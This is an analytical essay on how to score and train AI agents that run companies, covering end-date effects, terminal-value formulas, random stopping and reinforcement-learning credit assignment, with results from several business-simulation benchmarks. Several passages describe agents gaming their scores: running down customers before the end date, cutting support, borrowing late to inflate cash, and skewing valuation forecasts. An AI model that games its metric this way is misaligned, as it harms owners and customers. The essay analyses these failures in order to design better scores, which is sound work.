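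In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the law leaves the choice of horizon largely to directors. The state's Supreme Court has said that they should generally pursue the company's best interests "without regard to a fixed investment horizon". Lawyers generally take this to mean that directors can put other groups, such as employees, ahead of shareholders' short-term interests if doing so adds to long-term shareholder value. Some judges lean further towards the long term. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Shareholder Primacy* (2019) discusses the PLX case, in which the Delaware judge Travis Laster took the view that stockholders as a whole had an interest in longer-term strategies. The article treats it as unsettled whether shareholders or the state chooses a company's purpose. It notes that in practice courts enforce directors' duties only when shareholders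 are in dispute. Owners who agree on a five-year or ten-year score are therefore largely free to adopt it.

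## Scoring by value at an end date

A board can also score its AI executive once, by the company's value on a fixed date. That score needs a terminal value because the company carries on after the date. If the terminal value omits something, the executive can use it up without lowering its score and has no reason to build more of it.

Suppose the pump maker's board scores the executive only on the cash in the bank at the end of year ten. At the start of that year, cutting customer support (Project A) adds $3m to the score, because the losses begin after the scoring date. Starting the research (Project B) subtracts $6m. The executive would also raise its score by skipping maintenance on the plant, or by selling the plant and renting it back.

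More generally, suppose an asset costs c to build, will be worth w to the owners after the end date, and adds v to the score. The owners want it if w is above c, but the executive builds it only if v is above c, and will sell it to anyone who offers more than v. If the score counts only cash, v is zero for every other asset.

### A start-up scored on its final cash

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) uses this score in a simulation where an AI agent runs NovaMind, a fictional subscription-software company, for 500 days. The company starts with $1m and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

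The agent makes decisions every simulated week, using 34 tools that cover pricing, advertising, product development, computing capacity, customer support and sales negotiations. It can search the company's records but can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay. Subscribers pay every 30 days and leave if the product is no longer good enough for its price. Competitors keep raising the standard customers expect. Each week the agent loses its conversation history and keeps only a memory file it writes for itself.

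Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, always with the same random seed. The table shows the best results, some weaker ones, and those of a simple rule-based program.

| Agent | Best final cash | Bankrupt runs | Average days survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6m | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3m | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4m | 1 of 3 | 378 |
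| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37m | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.08m | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03m | 2 of 3 | 401 |
| Rule-based program | $15.8m | None | 500 |

Only the first three models finished any run with more than the starting $1m. Bankruptcy ended 25 of the 48 runs, and four models went bankrupt in every run. Ranking models by their best run hides a lot of risk. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs failed at around day 190, so its average final cash was under $4m.

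The rule-based program beat every model with a very simple strategy. It set its prices once, concentrated on one group of customers, spent a fixed amount on development and advertising, and adjusted capacity to recent use. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because Chen and colleagues chose the program's settings from 24 combinations, using the same random seed as the test. The program also took the best advertising channel from the simulator's table, while the models had to infer it from sales records. Even so, $15.8m is far below the limit, which the researchers loosely estimate at $2.2bn.

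The program did not adjust its spending for the end date. It was still spending about $7,000 a day on development and advertising in the last month, though most of the benefit would have come after day 500. Stopping this spending 30 days early would have saved about $0.2m, minus any revenue lost in that month. An agent maximizing only the score would have stopped, though an owner who meant to keep the company would probably have objected.

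In another test, the researchers cut the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximise cash over that period. No model finished with more than it started with. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models pursue even short-term goals poorly. But 50 days is very little time to recover an investment in this market. In the full simulation, Claude Fable 5's best run was down to about $626,000 on day 30 before reaching $12.6m. Spending almost nothing might have been the best 50-day plan, and the models evidently didn't follow it.

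### Where the customers went

Of the three successful runs, only Claude Fable 5's still had customers in the final week. Claude Opus 4.8 built a larger customer base early on but had lost all of it by the middle of the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol grew even faster, then gradually lost its customers and had none by day 420. On day 500, its owners would have received $11.3m and a company with no customers.

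Chen and colleagues don't test whether the scoring rule, which gives remaining customers no value, caused either wind-down. Claude Opus 4.8's notes give that explanation some support, because they show a move towards harvesting (taking cash out of a business instead of building it up). But the timing doesn't fit very well. A customer who stayed with GPT-5.6 Sol's company from day 420 would have made two or three more payments before the end. An agent trying to maximise final cash would give those up only if the customers cost more to serve than they paid.

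Competition may well have driven GPT-5.6 Sol to give up its customers under any sensible score, if its margins were as thin as those Claude Fable 5 forecast on day 469. The company in that forecast had 7,061 customers, who owed about $1.18m a month between them, but in the central case five more weeks of business would add only about $16,000 to cash.

The same forecast contains better evidence of an end-date effect, though a milder one. The agent plans to cut weekly spending on operations, which includes customer support, from $35,000 to $28,000, then to $14,000 in the last full week, while it assumes that about 85% of customers due for renewal will stay. It also appears to plan a week of cheaper, lower-quality service when only 325 customers are due to renew. Both choices make sense if customers' goodwill has no value after day 500. But this is one forecast from one run, and the agent may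 have changed its plans.

Researchers could settle the question by running GPT-5.6 Sol under the original score and under one that adds the expected future profit from each customer left on day 500. If the wind-down disappeared under the second score, the original score's omission of that profit would be the likely cause. They could also move the end to day 1,000 and tell the agent. Its customers should then run out around day 920 if it was preparing for the end, but still around day 420 if competition was the cause. Since two of the model's three runs went bankrupt, getting ten complete runs for each version might take about 30 attempts. The best run cost $153 in model fees, so each version would cost less than about $5,000.

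### Eight companies in one market

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) also uses a 500-day simulation, but with eight AI-run companies competing for the same customers. Each company starts with $500,000 in cash and inventory worth $16,000. The score is final cash plus the liquidation value of the remaining inventory, roughly a fifth of its initial list price, minus the starting value of $516,000. It excludes production capacity, accumulated product knowledge, customer goodwill and unfinished projects.

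The agents' instructions include most of this. They tell the agents to compare each investment's payback with the days remaining, and state that projects, knowledge and capacity have no separate value at the end. An agent that ran down its company in the last weeks would therefore be following its instructions.

Across 27 simulations, GPT-6 Astra gained about $117,000 on average, GPT-5.6 Sol about $98,000, and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. A fixed-rule program lost $47,000 on average, and the other five models each lost more than that. Of the 216 company results, 145 were losses and 16 were bankruptcies. Leaving out the value of the remaining stock didn't change the ranking, which isn't surprising because the stock was worth so little. The ranking might still change if the score included goodwill or knowledge.

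CEO Arena doesn't confirm the pattern from CEO-Bench. Yan and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol spent heavily on marketing and capacity, then reduced capacity as demand weakened. They link the reduction to demand, not to the approaching end date. GPT-6 Astra repeatedly trimmed stock and unused capacity, which is sensible management at any time.

The study adds a measure that diversified shareholders might want. The researchers replaced one AI executive at a time with the fixed-rule program and compared the results for every company. With GPT-6 Astra in place of the program, the other seven companies together did about $350,000 better. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they did about $221,000 worse, which was more than its own company gained. A pension fund that owned all eight companies would have preferred the program to GPT-5.6 Sol. But these effects varied a lot between runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol's effect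 on the whole market was positive in one of the three economic scenarios.

### Five times revenue, plus cash

Adding a value for the continuing business is the obvious way to improve a cash score. Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, did this in a simulation called EnterpriseArena, in which an agent manages the finances of a consumer lender for 132 months. The lender starts with $15m in cash, 5,000 borrowers, no debt and 10.5 million shares at $10 each. A company that runs out of cash scores zero. Otherwise the score is

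5 × (revenue over the last 12 months) + cash − $5,000 × (number of tool calls).

Tool calls are requests for information, such as a cash forecast, and the charge stands for staff time. Each month the agent can close the books to get accurate accounts, try to raise money, or do nothing.

Han and colleagues report that only 16% of the AI runs survived all 132 months, although the survival rates they list for the eleven models average 19%. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when economic conditions turned bad. The best model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, survived 80% of its runs and averaged $78.8m. Gemini 3.1 Pro survived 50%, four other models survived 20% each, and the remaining five never survived. One of those five, GPT-5.4, did nothing in 99% of months.

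Two human finance professionals also took part, and both survived, with an average score of $152.2m. They closed the books in 94% of months and built up cash before the downturn. Two people are a small sample, but their approach was clearly different.

As a measure of shareholder return, the formula has two serious faults. First, it counts revenue at five times its amount, regardless of what it cost to bring in. An executive that spends $3 to bring in each extra dollar of revenue in the final year has $2 less in cash but gains $5 in revenue value, so its score rises by $3. It could do this by selling at a loss or by spending more on advertising to win customers than they will ever bring in. Agents in EnterpriseArena have no direct way to buy revenue, so this fault doesn't affect the benchmark's results. A real AI executive that controlled prices and advertising could easily exploit it.

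The agents can exploit the second fault by issuing shares or borrowing, because the money raised counts as cash and the score deducts nothing for the new investors' share of the company or for debt still outstanding at the end. Under the appendix's rules, each successful share issue multiplies the chance of the next one by 0.75, and lenders refuse companies with too much debt. Interest and repayments also reduce later cash. But a $50m loan that arrives in month 132 raises the score by about $50m, and nearly all its costs come later.

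The amounts in the results are large.

| | Final score | Raised from new shares | Raised from loans | Final cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human professionals | $152.2m | $131.1m | $76.0m | $136.7m |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $78.8m | $70.5m | $21.8m | $65.3m |

Subtracting the money raised from new shares lowers the humans' score to about $21m, before deducting any unpaid debt. The original owners' shares were worth $105m at the starting price. The professionals didn't necessarily destroy value, because the formula may well undervalue a lender whose main asset is its loans. The score doesn't measure what the original owners earned. Han and colleagues designed it to test survival and the use of scarce resources, and it suits that purpose better. A board could repair the second fault by using the dollar score described earlier, which treats new share capital as a negative dividend, and by subtracting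 outstanding debt.

### A market price or a discounted-cash-flow value

The choice of formula can affect the score more than the executive's performance does. The table applies three formulas to Claude Fable 5's software company, using the agent's forecast from day 469. All figures are rough.

| Terminal value | Company's worth |
| --- | --- |
| Cash only | $12.6m |
| Cash, plus the forecast profit continuing for ever, discounted at 8% a year | About $15m |
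| Cash, plus five times a year's revenue at the current rate | About $83m |

A multiple from financial-technology companies is clearly wrong for a business that barely breaks even. The middle figure is still generous, because the forecast relies on cutting support and many customers were leaving.

For a listed company, the board can use the market price. Investors consider the customers, research, debts and reputation that a simple formula leaves out, and the price per share allows for dilution. But the executive can raise its score through any false impression that lasts until the end date. Averaging prices from the third year after that date would catch even the two-year sales deception, though the score would then partly reflect the successor's work. Investors may also pay less for the shares before the end date if they know the date and expect the executive to run down the business.

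An unlisted company has no market price, and nor does a simulated one unless the developer models investors. An actual sale is a good substitute, since a buyer with its own money at stake will inspect the business. Otherwise the board needs an appraisal, usually based on discounted cash flow. If the company will produce cash C next year, growing at a rate g for ever, and the discount rate is r, its value is

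C / (r − g).

With $10m expected next year and a discount rate of 8%, the company is worth $167m at 2% growth and $200m at 3%. One percentage point of growth therefore adds $33m to the valuation, and nobody can forecast growth that precisely for the distant future. An AI executive that supplies the forecast has a strong incentive to be optimistic.

A ten-year score that excludes the terminal value also leaves out a large part of what the company is worth. For a company growing at 2%, cash from after year ten makes up 56% of its value today.

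The formula can also make a last-minute trick much more profitable. If the appraiser estimates the next year's cash by adding 2% growth to the final year's figure, each extra dollar in the final year adds $17 to the terminal value (1.02 / 0.06). Cutting customer support brings in $3m that year and appears to add another $51m to the company's value, although the cut really loses $3.4m. Basing the estimate on the average of the last five years reduces the false gain to about $10m, which is still far too much.

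Fixing the growth and discount rates at the start would give the executive one less way to manipulate the valuation. The appraiser should also work for the board, see the executive's full decision log, and adjust for unusual cuts in maintenance, support and research. The valuation would still depend on judgement, and an executive that has worked with the same appraiser for years may learn what persuades them.

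### Making the end date unpredictable

If the executive doesn't know when scoring will end, it can't time a final round of cuts. Hiding a fixed date is a weak way to achieve this, because an agent trained on thousands of simulations that all stop on day 500 may learn to behave differently as day 500 approaches.

Choosing the end date at random from a fixed range helps only at first. Suppose scoring is equally likely to end in any of the 16 quarters of years nine to twelve. The chance that it ends in the first of these quarters is 1 in 16. If the simulation reaches the 15th, the chance that scoring ends there is 1 in 2, and in the 16th it is certain. As this chance rises, the incentive to run down the company returns.

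A constant chance of stopping avoids this, because the expected time remaining never gets shorter. With a 2% chance of stopping each quarter, cash arriving k quarters from now counts only if the simulation lasts that long, which has a probability of 0.98ᵏ. The expected score is therefore

(0.98γ) × (cash in quarter 1) + (0.98γ)² × (cash in quarter 2) + …

so random stopping acts like multiplying γ by 0.98. No terminal value is necessary if the simulation can run for as long as chance dictates, because every future quarter has some chance of counting.

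A developer who adds this extra discount to the owners' own will make the executive too impatient. With γ at 0.981, the combined factor is about 0.961, a discount rate of 17% a year instead of 8%, and Project B's value falls from $4.5m to $0.8m. The developer should instead set γ to 1, so that all the discounting comes from the chance of stopping. A 2% chance per quarter gives a rate of about 8.4% a year, close to the owners' 8%.

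These simulations would last 50 quarters on average, and about 45% would run for more than ten years. Their lengths would vary widely, which would make the scores noisier, so the developer would need more runs. The agent would have less reason to be patient in shorter simulations. If CEO-Bench stopped at random after an average of 500 days, the chance of stopping would be 0.2% a day, equivalent to a discount rate of about 108% a year. Random stopping would remove the final rush for cash, but the agent would still have little reason to build anything that is slow to pay off.

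A board can't close a real company at random. It could choose the valuation date at random so that the executive couldn't target a particular day, but it would still need a market price or an appraisal on that date.

### Estimating value beyond the cut-off

Reinforcement learning researchers have faced a similar problem with much simpler tasks. They often stop a simulation after a fixed number of steps to save time, even though the task has no natural end. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes this from tasks that actually end at the limit.

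If the deadline is real, they argued, the agent should receive the remaining time as part of what it observes. Otherwise two situations that look identical may call for different actions, because one is near the end and the other isn't. If the limit is only a convenience, the training method should assume that the task continues. At the last step, it should learn from

reward + γ × (estimated value of the next situation)

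instead of from the reward alone. The estimate comes from the agent's value function, so the cut-off no longer teaches the agent that the future is worthless.

An owner who intends to keep the company is in the second case, even if each simulation stops after ten years. The developer of an agent for CEO-Bench could estimate what 7,000 customers are worth on day 500 from the cash that companies with similar customers earned after earlier dates. That would work only if conditions were similar, but competitors in this simulation become stronger over time. The developer would have to continue some runs well past day 500 to check the estimates. The developer might also have to add a value function, because some common ways of training language models don't use one.

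A learned estimate can have the same faults as a formula. If it overvalues customers, training will reward the agent for buying too many just before the cut-off, much as valuing the company at five times revenue would. But the developer can correct a learned estimate with evidence from longer runs, while a fixed multiple stays wrong until someone changes it.

### Chief executives in their last years

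Human chief executives face end dates too, when they retire or move on. In the classic study, *Executive Incentives and the Horizon Problem* (1991), Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan found that chief executives in research-intensive industries spent less on research and development in their final years in office. Accounting rules generally require companies to deduct research spending from profit immediately, so cutting it raises current earnings, while the harm from any lost products falls on a successor.

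Dechow and Sloan found that the cuts were smaller where the chief executive owned more of the company's shares, as we'd expect if a stake in the company's later value weakens the end-date effect. They also found no matching fall in investments such as buildings and equipment, where accounting rules spread the cost over several years. This suggests that executives cut the spending their performance measure penalised, rather than becoming less willing to invest in general.

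Murphy and Zimmerman (1993), in *Financial Performance Surrounding CEO Turnover*, challenged this interpretation. A company doing badly may both cut research and lose its chief executive, without either causing the other. They examined research, advertising, capital spending and accounting choices together, and concluded that poor performance explained most of the changes around a chief executive's departure. Managers seemed to have used their discretion mainly at companies that were already struggling. Dechow and Sloan had found no link between the research cuts and poor performance, so the two studies differ in their findings as well as their interpretations.

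The human evidence therefore gives only moderate support for expecting an end-date effect, but it may understate the effect in an AI executive. A retiring chief executive usually cares about their reputation, may join other companies' boards, and often keeps shares after leaving. A system trained only on final cash has none of these reasons to protect the company after the end date, unless its earlier training happened to give it one.

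## Tracing a late return to the decisions behind it

Suppose the pump maker's AI executive makes 50 decisions a week and the board scores it on three-year return. After three years, it has made about 7,800 decisions and received one score. Some decisions helped, some did harm and most made little difference, but the score is the same for all of them. A developer who wants to train the system on that score needs a rule for dividing the credit among the decisions.

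### Crediting four decisions

A run with four decisions illustrates the standard rules. Before and after each decision, a value function estimates the final result, in millions of dollars beyond what shareholders required. The actual result is 14. The table shows how much credit each decision gets.

| Decision | Estimate before and after | Monte Carlo | Temporal difference | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
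| Raise prices | 10, then 12 | +4 | +2 | +0.6 | +3.3 |
| Cut customer support | 12, then 7 | +2 | −5 | −2.8 | +1.4 |
| Hire a sales team | 7, then 9 | +7 | +2 | +4.5 | +6.8 |
| Sign a new supplier | 9, then 14 (actual) | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |

Monte Carlo learning waits until the end of a run and credits every decision with the full result, which is 14 here. Developers usually subtract the estimate made just before each decision, as in the table. The support cut still gets +2, because the supplier contract later turned out better than expected. Such surprises make the credit from a single run noisy, but they cancel out over many runs, so the cut's average credit approaches its true effect.

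Temporal-difference learning immediately credits each decision with its TD error, which here is the change in the estimate, so the support cut gets −5 whatever happens afterwards. This is much less noisy, but it depends on the estimates. Suppose the value function counts the savings from the cut but not the customers who will leave. The estimate then rises from 12 to 15, and the cut gets +3. When the customers leave, the method assigns the loss to whatever the executive is doing at the time, which here is hiring the sales team. More runs won't remove this bias unless the value function improves.

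The value function learns by moving each estimate part of the way towards the next one. If a run has four decisions and every estimate starts at 10, the first run changes only the estimate just before the last decision, the second changes the one before that, and the starting estimate doesn't change until the fourth. With 7,800 decisions, this simplest version would need 7,800 runs for the result to affect the starting estimate, even if the same situations came up every time. Developers can speed this up by replaying stored runs or by crediting several steps at once.

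The weight λ on later TD errors mixes the two methods, with 0 giving pure temporal-difference learning and 1 giving pure Monte Carlo. With λ at 0.5, the credit for the support cut is −5 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 5, or about −2.8.

With λ at 0.95 and no discounting, a consequence 100 steps away keeps only about 0.6% of its weight (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). At 50 decisions a week, 100 steps is two weeks. Anything later has to reach the decision through the value function. For a listed company, the share price can serve as that function, with the faults already described. To keep 37% of the weight after three years, λ would have to be about 0.99987, which is practically Monte Carlo.

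### How many runs the noise demands

A developer can estimate how much the noise matters before training anything. Suppose half of N runs include a certain decision and half don't, the decision changes the final result by d, and results otherwise vary with a standard deviation of σ. For the difference between the halves to reach a t-statistic of 2, the developer needs

N = 16 × (σ/d)².

Suppose the pump maker is worth $100m and its three-year return, after subtracting the returns of similar companies, has a standard deviation of about 28%, in line with the best case for peer comparison. Detecting the $3.4m harm from the support cut would then take about 1,100 runs, while detecting the $20,000 effect of a single weekly price change would take more than 30 million.

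The executive doesn't have to learn about each price separately. If it follows one pricing rule for three years, 156 weekly gains of $20,000 add up to $3.1m, and about 1,300 runs are enough to compare that rule with another. Training on a late result can therefore teach a habit in far fewer runs than it needs to judge an individual choice. This helps more with pricing than with decisions like the new plant, which the company makes once.

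### Equal credit in group comparison

Developers of language models often do without a value function, because training one as large as the model itself is expensive and can be unstable. A common alternative is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which runs the same task several times and compares the results. In its usual form, every action in a run gets the same credit:

(the run's reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

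If four runs of the pump company end at 14, 6, 12 and 8, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is about 3.2. GRPO scores each run as a whole, so every action in the best run gets the same advantage of +1.3, including the support cut. With enough runs, those that include the cut will do worse on average and training will discourage it, but the number of runs needed is the problem.

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveyed 69 papers on this problem from January 2024 to July 2026. Zhang estimates that the signal for each action is roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns than in a single-turn task, but also says that no fixed multiplier holds. Agents trained on whole-run rewards can fall into an "echo trap", where they settle into repeating the same safe actions. Zhang does not rank the newer methods because the papers use different models, tasks and budgets. Of the 42 papers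 examined in detail, only 10 reported repeated training runs.

Most of these methods replace the equal credit with finer-grained credit. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), known as GiGPO, keeps the comparison between runs and adds one between actions taken in the same situation. If two runs reach the same web page and click different links, the method can compare the links. It finds these matches in runs it already has, because starting extra runs from every situation would take too much computation. This works for a shopping site because it has few enough pages, but two simulated companies will hardly ever be in the same situation after a few weeks of different decisions.

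Step-level credit is also noisy, because a comparison within one situation may involve only two or three runs. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore mixes whole-run and step-level credit, setting the mix for each action according to how unlikely the response was under the model.

Another approach is to train a critic, a separate model that scores each turn, and give it information that the agent won't have once deployed, such as the correct answer or the rest of the run. This could help a good deal in a company simulation. The CEO-Bench simulator, for example, contains customer satisfaction figures that the agent can't see. A critic with those figures could detect the fall in satisfaction and penalise the support cut in the week it happened, and the executive would still learn to act on ordinary business records.

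Several of these methods descend from *RUDDER* (2018). *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) explains that RUDDER trains a network with a memory for sequences to predict a run's return, then splits the prediction into a contribution from each step. A step's contribution is the change in the predicted return. If the network made the same predictions as our value function, the four decisions would get +2, −5, +2 and +5, as in temporal-difference learning. But the network learns from the final returns directly, so it doesn't have to pass a late result back one decision at a time. In *RUDDER*'s tests, learning by Monte Carlo took almost seven times as long with a delay of 50 as with a delay of 10, while RUDDER's learning time hardly changed.

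### Judging actions in hindsight

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, let the language model judge its own past actions once it has seen how the run ended. Their method, HCAPO, works as follows:

1. The agent completes a group of runs, and GRPO gives each run its usual credit.
2. The developer adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures how probable the model now finds each action it took.
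3. Dividing that probability by the average for the run gives a ratio, which the method keeps within fixed limits. An action with a ratio above 1 fits the success better than the run's other actions do.
4. The method multiplies the ratio by the run's discounted reward, rescales the result and adds it to the GRPO credit. In successful runs it drops any negative adjustment.

HCAPO scores only the actions the agent took, although Zhang's survey describes it as generating alternatives. As a result, it takes up only about 8% of training time.

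Tan and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a specified product. The table shows success rates for a model with 7 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |

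HCAPO's agents also learned to skip useless steps, finishing WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps against 7.8 with GRPO. HCAPO's advantage over GiGPO is well within the variation between training runs. The gains over GRPO look large, but Tan and colleagues took the figures for the older methods from earlier papers. *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.4% for GRPO on WebShop with the same model, which is higher than HCAPO's own result. It reports 73.4% for GRPO on ALFWorld, so HCAPO's gain there is more convincing.

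Zhu and colleagues also show that when each action always leads to the same next situation, the hindsight ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. An action that raises the chance from 40% to 50% gets a ratio of 1.25. They estimate these chances by merging the runs wherever they pass through the same situation, which requires no extra use of the model. Their method reaches 96.9% on ALFWorld and 82.4% on WebShop. Using the best observed continuation instead of the average lowered a smaller model's ALFWorld success from 95.7% to 90.1%, so it is better to judge an action by what usually follows.

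Neither version carries over easily to a company. The simple formula doesn't hold because the same price rise may or may not start a price war. Asking a model to judge decisions in hindsight is also unreliable, because knowing the outcome doesn't separate luck from skill. Suppose copper prices fall and the pump maker has a very good three years. A model told of the success may find the support cut quite probable, since successful companies often control their costs. The training would then reinforce a decision that lost $3.4m.

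### Restarting from a recorded morning

A more direct way to learn what a decision contributed is to go back and try a different one. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) does this in SMB Bench, a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler where an agent handles supply for 90 days. If the agent delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant gradually orders less. Three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short reduce that customer's order volume by two-thirds. The final score includes a deduction for customers' reduced future orders, so the agent can't gain by neglecting customers just before the end.

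Current models handle these delays badly. Only 3 of 16 models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. Customers reacted to short deliveries in 323 quarters, and the models wrote down the connection in 69 of them. In 12 of those 69, they protected all their customers within three days of writing it down. An executive with fixed weights has to make such connections itself while it works, and these models often failed to act on the connections they made.

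To train a better buyer, Bansal and colleagues took recorded runs by stronger models and picked a morning between days 60 and 85. They restored the business to its state that morning and had Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, run it to the end of the quarter four times. Each continuation faced the same random events as the recorded run and earned a reward of 1 if it finished with more profit than that run, and 0 otherwise. If only one of the four succeeded, its actions got a credit of +3 and the actions in the other three got −1. Training used only 64 continuations.

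The researchers then compared the trained and untrained models, with identical instructions, over 12 quarters at a business that neither had seen.

| | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average result per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times it withdrew protection from customers, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters losing more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

The trained model kept its commitments to customers much more consistently. Its profit gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be chance. GPT-6 Astra made $1,969 a quarter at the same business, though with different instructions. The trained model had about as much total supply as Astra but spent nearly three times as much on emergency purchases, because it held too little stock to meet its commitments. Training never began before day 60, so it gave no direct credit to stocking decisions in the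 first two months. Bansal and colleagues suggest starting training from earlier mornings next.

The all-or-nothing reward ignores how much profit a continuation makes, which could encourage the kind of gambling that thresholds produce in executive pay. The researchers used it because, when they rewarded dollars instead, a crashed run counted as a $65,000 loss. That made the other continuations from that morning look excellent by comparison, even ones that earned over $3,000 less than the recording.

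### How a company differs

Zhang notes that researchers have tested current credit methods on runs of 5 to 30 turns. The pump maker's 7,800 decisions are 260 times the top of that range.

| Setting | Length of one run | Time covered | Repeatable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld and WebShop | 5 to 20 turns | No calendar | Yes |
| SMB Bench training | 5 to 30 mornings, with up to 60 tool calls each | Up to 30 simulated days | Yes, from any recorded morning |
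| CEO-Bench | About 71 weekly rounds | 500 simulated days | Yes |
| CEO Arena | About 770 model replies per company | 500 simulated days | Yes |
| The pump maker | About 7,800 decisions | Three years | No |

The last column matters most. Zhu and colleagues updated their model 150 times, each time on new runs. At a real company with three-year runs, 150 updates would take 450 years, with only one run per update. The pump maker also can't go back to before the support cut and try the alternative. Training on a long-run result therefore has to use simulators, past records or many companies at once.

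### What a simulator can establish

A simulator allows the cleanest comparison. Under Zhang's conditions, the developer restores the complete situation, including anything the agent can't see, tries each option, and continues both runs under the same rules. The average difference between the runs is then an unbiased estimate of the decision's effect. Sending a model the same conversation again doesn't meet these conditions if rivals' plans or customers' moods have changed.

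Using the same random events in both runs also removes much of the noise. If the results of paired runs have a correlation of 0.99, detecting the harm from the support cut takes about 12 runs instead of 1,100. This advantage shrinks as the horizon grows, because the two companies become less alike and the same event affects them differently.

All this establishes the effect only in the simulator. The real effect may differ, and small errors in the simulator compound over time. Suppose 3% of the pump maker's customers leave each quarter, but the simulator assumes 2%. The table shows how many customers would remain at each rate.

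| Time | Real customers left | Simulated customers left | Simulator's overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One quarter | 97.0% | 98.0% | 1% |
| Three years | 69.4% | 78.5% | 13% |
| Ten years | 29.6% | 44.6% | 51% |

Rare mistakes accumulate in a similar way. If each simulated week has a 0.1% chance of making the simulated company diverge from the real one, the chance of at least one divergence is about 14% after three years and 41% after ten. Each mistake can affect every later week, so in the worst case the error in the total score grows roughly with the square of the horizon, as long as the chance that a mistake has occurred remains small.

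If the simulator overestimates demand equally whether or not the executive cuts support, most of the error disappears when the developer compares the two cases. An error in how customers respond to the cut doesn't cancel this way, so it distorts the comparison. Training also tends to produce policies that exploit such errors, because cutting support scores well when simulated customers tolerate it more than real ones would.

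A developer can partly test the simulator by starting it from the company's position several years ago, feeding in the decisions that managers made, and comparing its forecasts with what happened after one quarter, one year and three years. If the forecasts are useless after two years, a simulated three-year score isn't very reliable. Even good forecasts show only that the simulator works for the kinds of decision that managers made.

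### What records and other companies can establish

Past records come from the real world, but they show only what happened after the option managers chose. Zhang names two requirements for learning a decision's effect from them. Managers must sometimes have chosen differently in comparable situations, and the records must include everything that influenced both the choice and the result.

A proof in the survey, restated here for the pump industry, shows how badly this can fail. Suppose managers cut support only in markets where customers care mainly about price, the records don't identify those markets, and every company did well. The cuts may have been essential in those markets and would have been harmless elsewhere. Or they may have made no difference where they were made and would have been ruinous elsewhere. The records would be identical, so no method could use them to determine whether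 cutting support helps on average.

Good records can also be used to train a model to copy them, but this can fail for more ordinary reasons. Bansal and colleagues trained another model on 65,235 tool calls from 44 profitable runs. When the model took over a business on day 60, it broke down in 17 of 24 attempts and never beat the recorded result. They suspect it failed because the public records leave out the reasoning behind each action.

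An AI executive's decision log can be a much better record, especially if it includes everything the system saw before each decision. The system can also choose at random when two options look about equally good, which removes hidden influences on the choice. Random choice works well for weekly prices and customer emails, but it can't help much with the plant, because there is only one.

Running many companies at once also provides real results for large decisions. Suppose a developer's system runs 40 similar companies and cuts support at 20 of them, chosen at random. Under the same assumptions as before, the expected t-statistic for the $3.4m effect after three years is only about 0.4. Reaching 2 would take about 1,100 companies, even if their results were independent. Forty companies can still help check a simulator. For instance, their data can show within a year or two how many customers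 leave after a cut, which is one of the surrogate measures a board might use anyway.

### Estimating whether a longer period is affordable

A longer scoring period makes each simulated run longer and, for a one-off decision, also increases the number of runs needed. If returns in different quarters are independent, the variance of the total grows in proportion to the length of the period, and so does N in the formula above. The total simulated time needed to learn about a decision with a fixed effect therefore grows with the square of the period.

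Yan and colleagues' agents used 8.25 billion tokens over 424 company runs of 500 days each, or about 19 million tokens per run. The table scales this figure to give rough estimates for other periods. For illustration, it assumes that 9,600 runs (150 updates of 64 runs) are enough for quarterly scoring and that a million tokens cost $1.

| Scoring period | Tokens per run | Runs for the same precision | Cost of the runs |
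| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One quarter | 3.6 million | 9,600 | $34,000 |
| Three years | 43 million | 115,200 | $4.9m |
| Ten years | 142 million | 384,000 | $55m |

These figures leave out building the simulator and updating the model's weights. They also assume that each run is given credit as a whole, as in GRPO, so branching from a shared point could reduce them greatly. For a habit such as a pricing rule, a longer horizon hardly raises the cost. The rule's effect is twelve times as large over three years as over a quarter, so the developer needs a twelfth as many runs, each twelve times as long.

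Zhang found no paper that systematically answers whether a fixed budget is better spent on many runs with crude credit or on fewer runs with precise credit. Zhang guesses that precise credit becomes the better choice as runs get longer.

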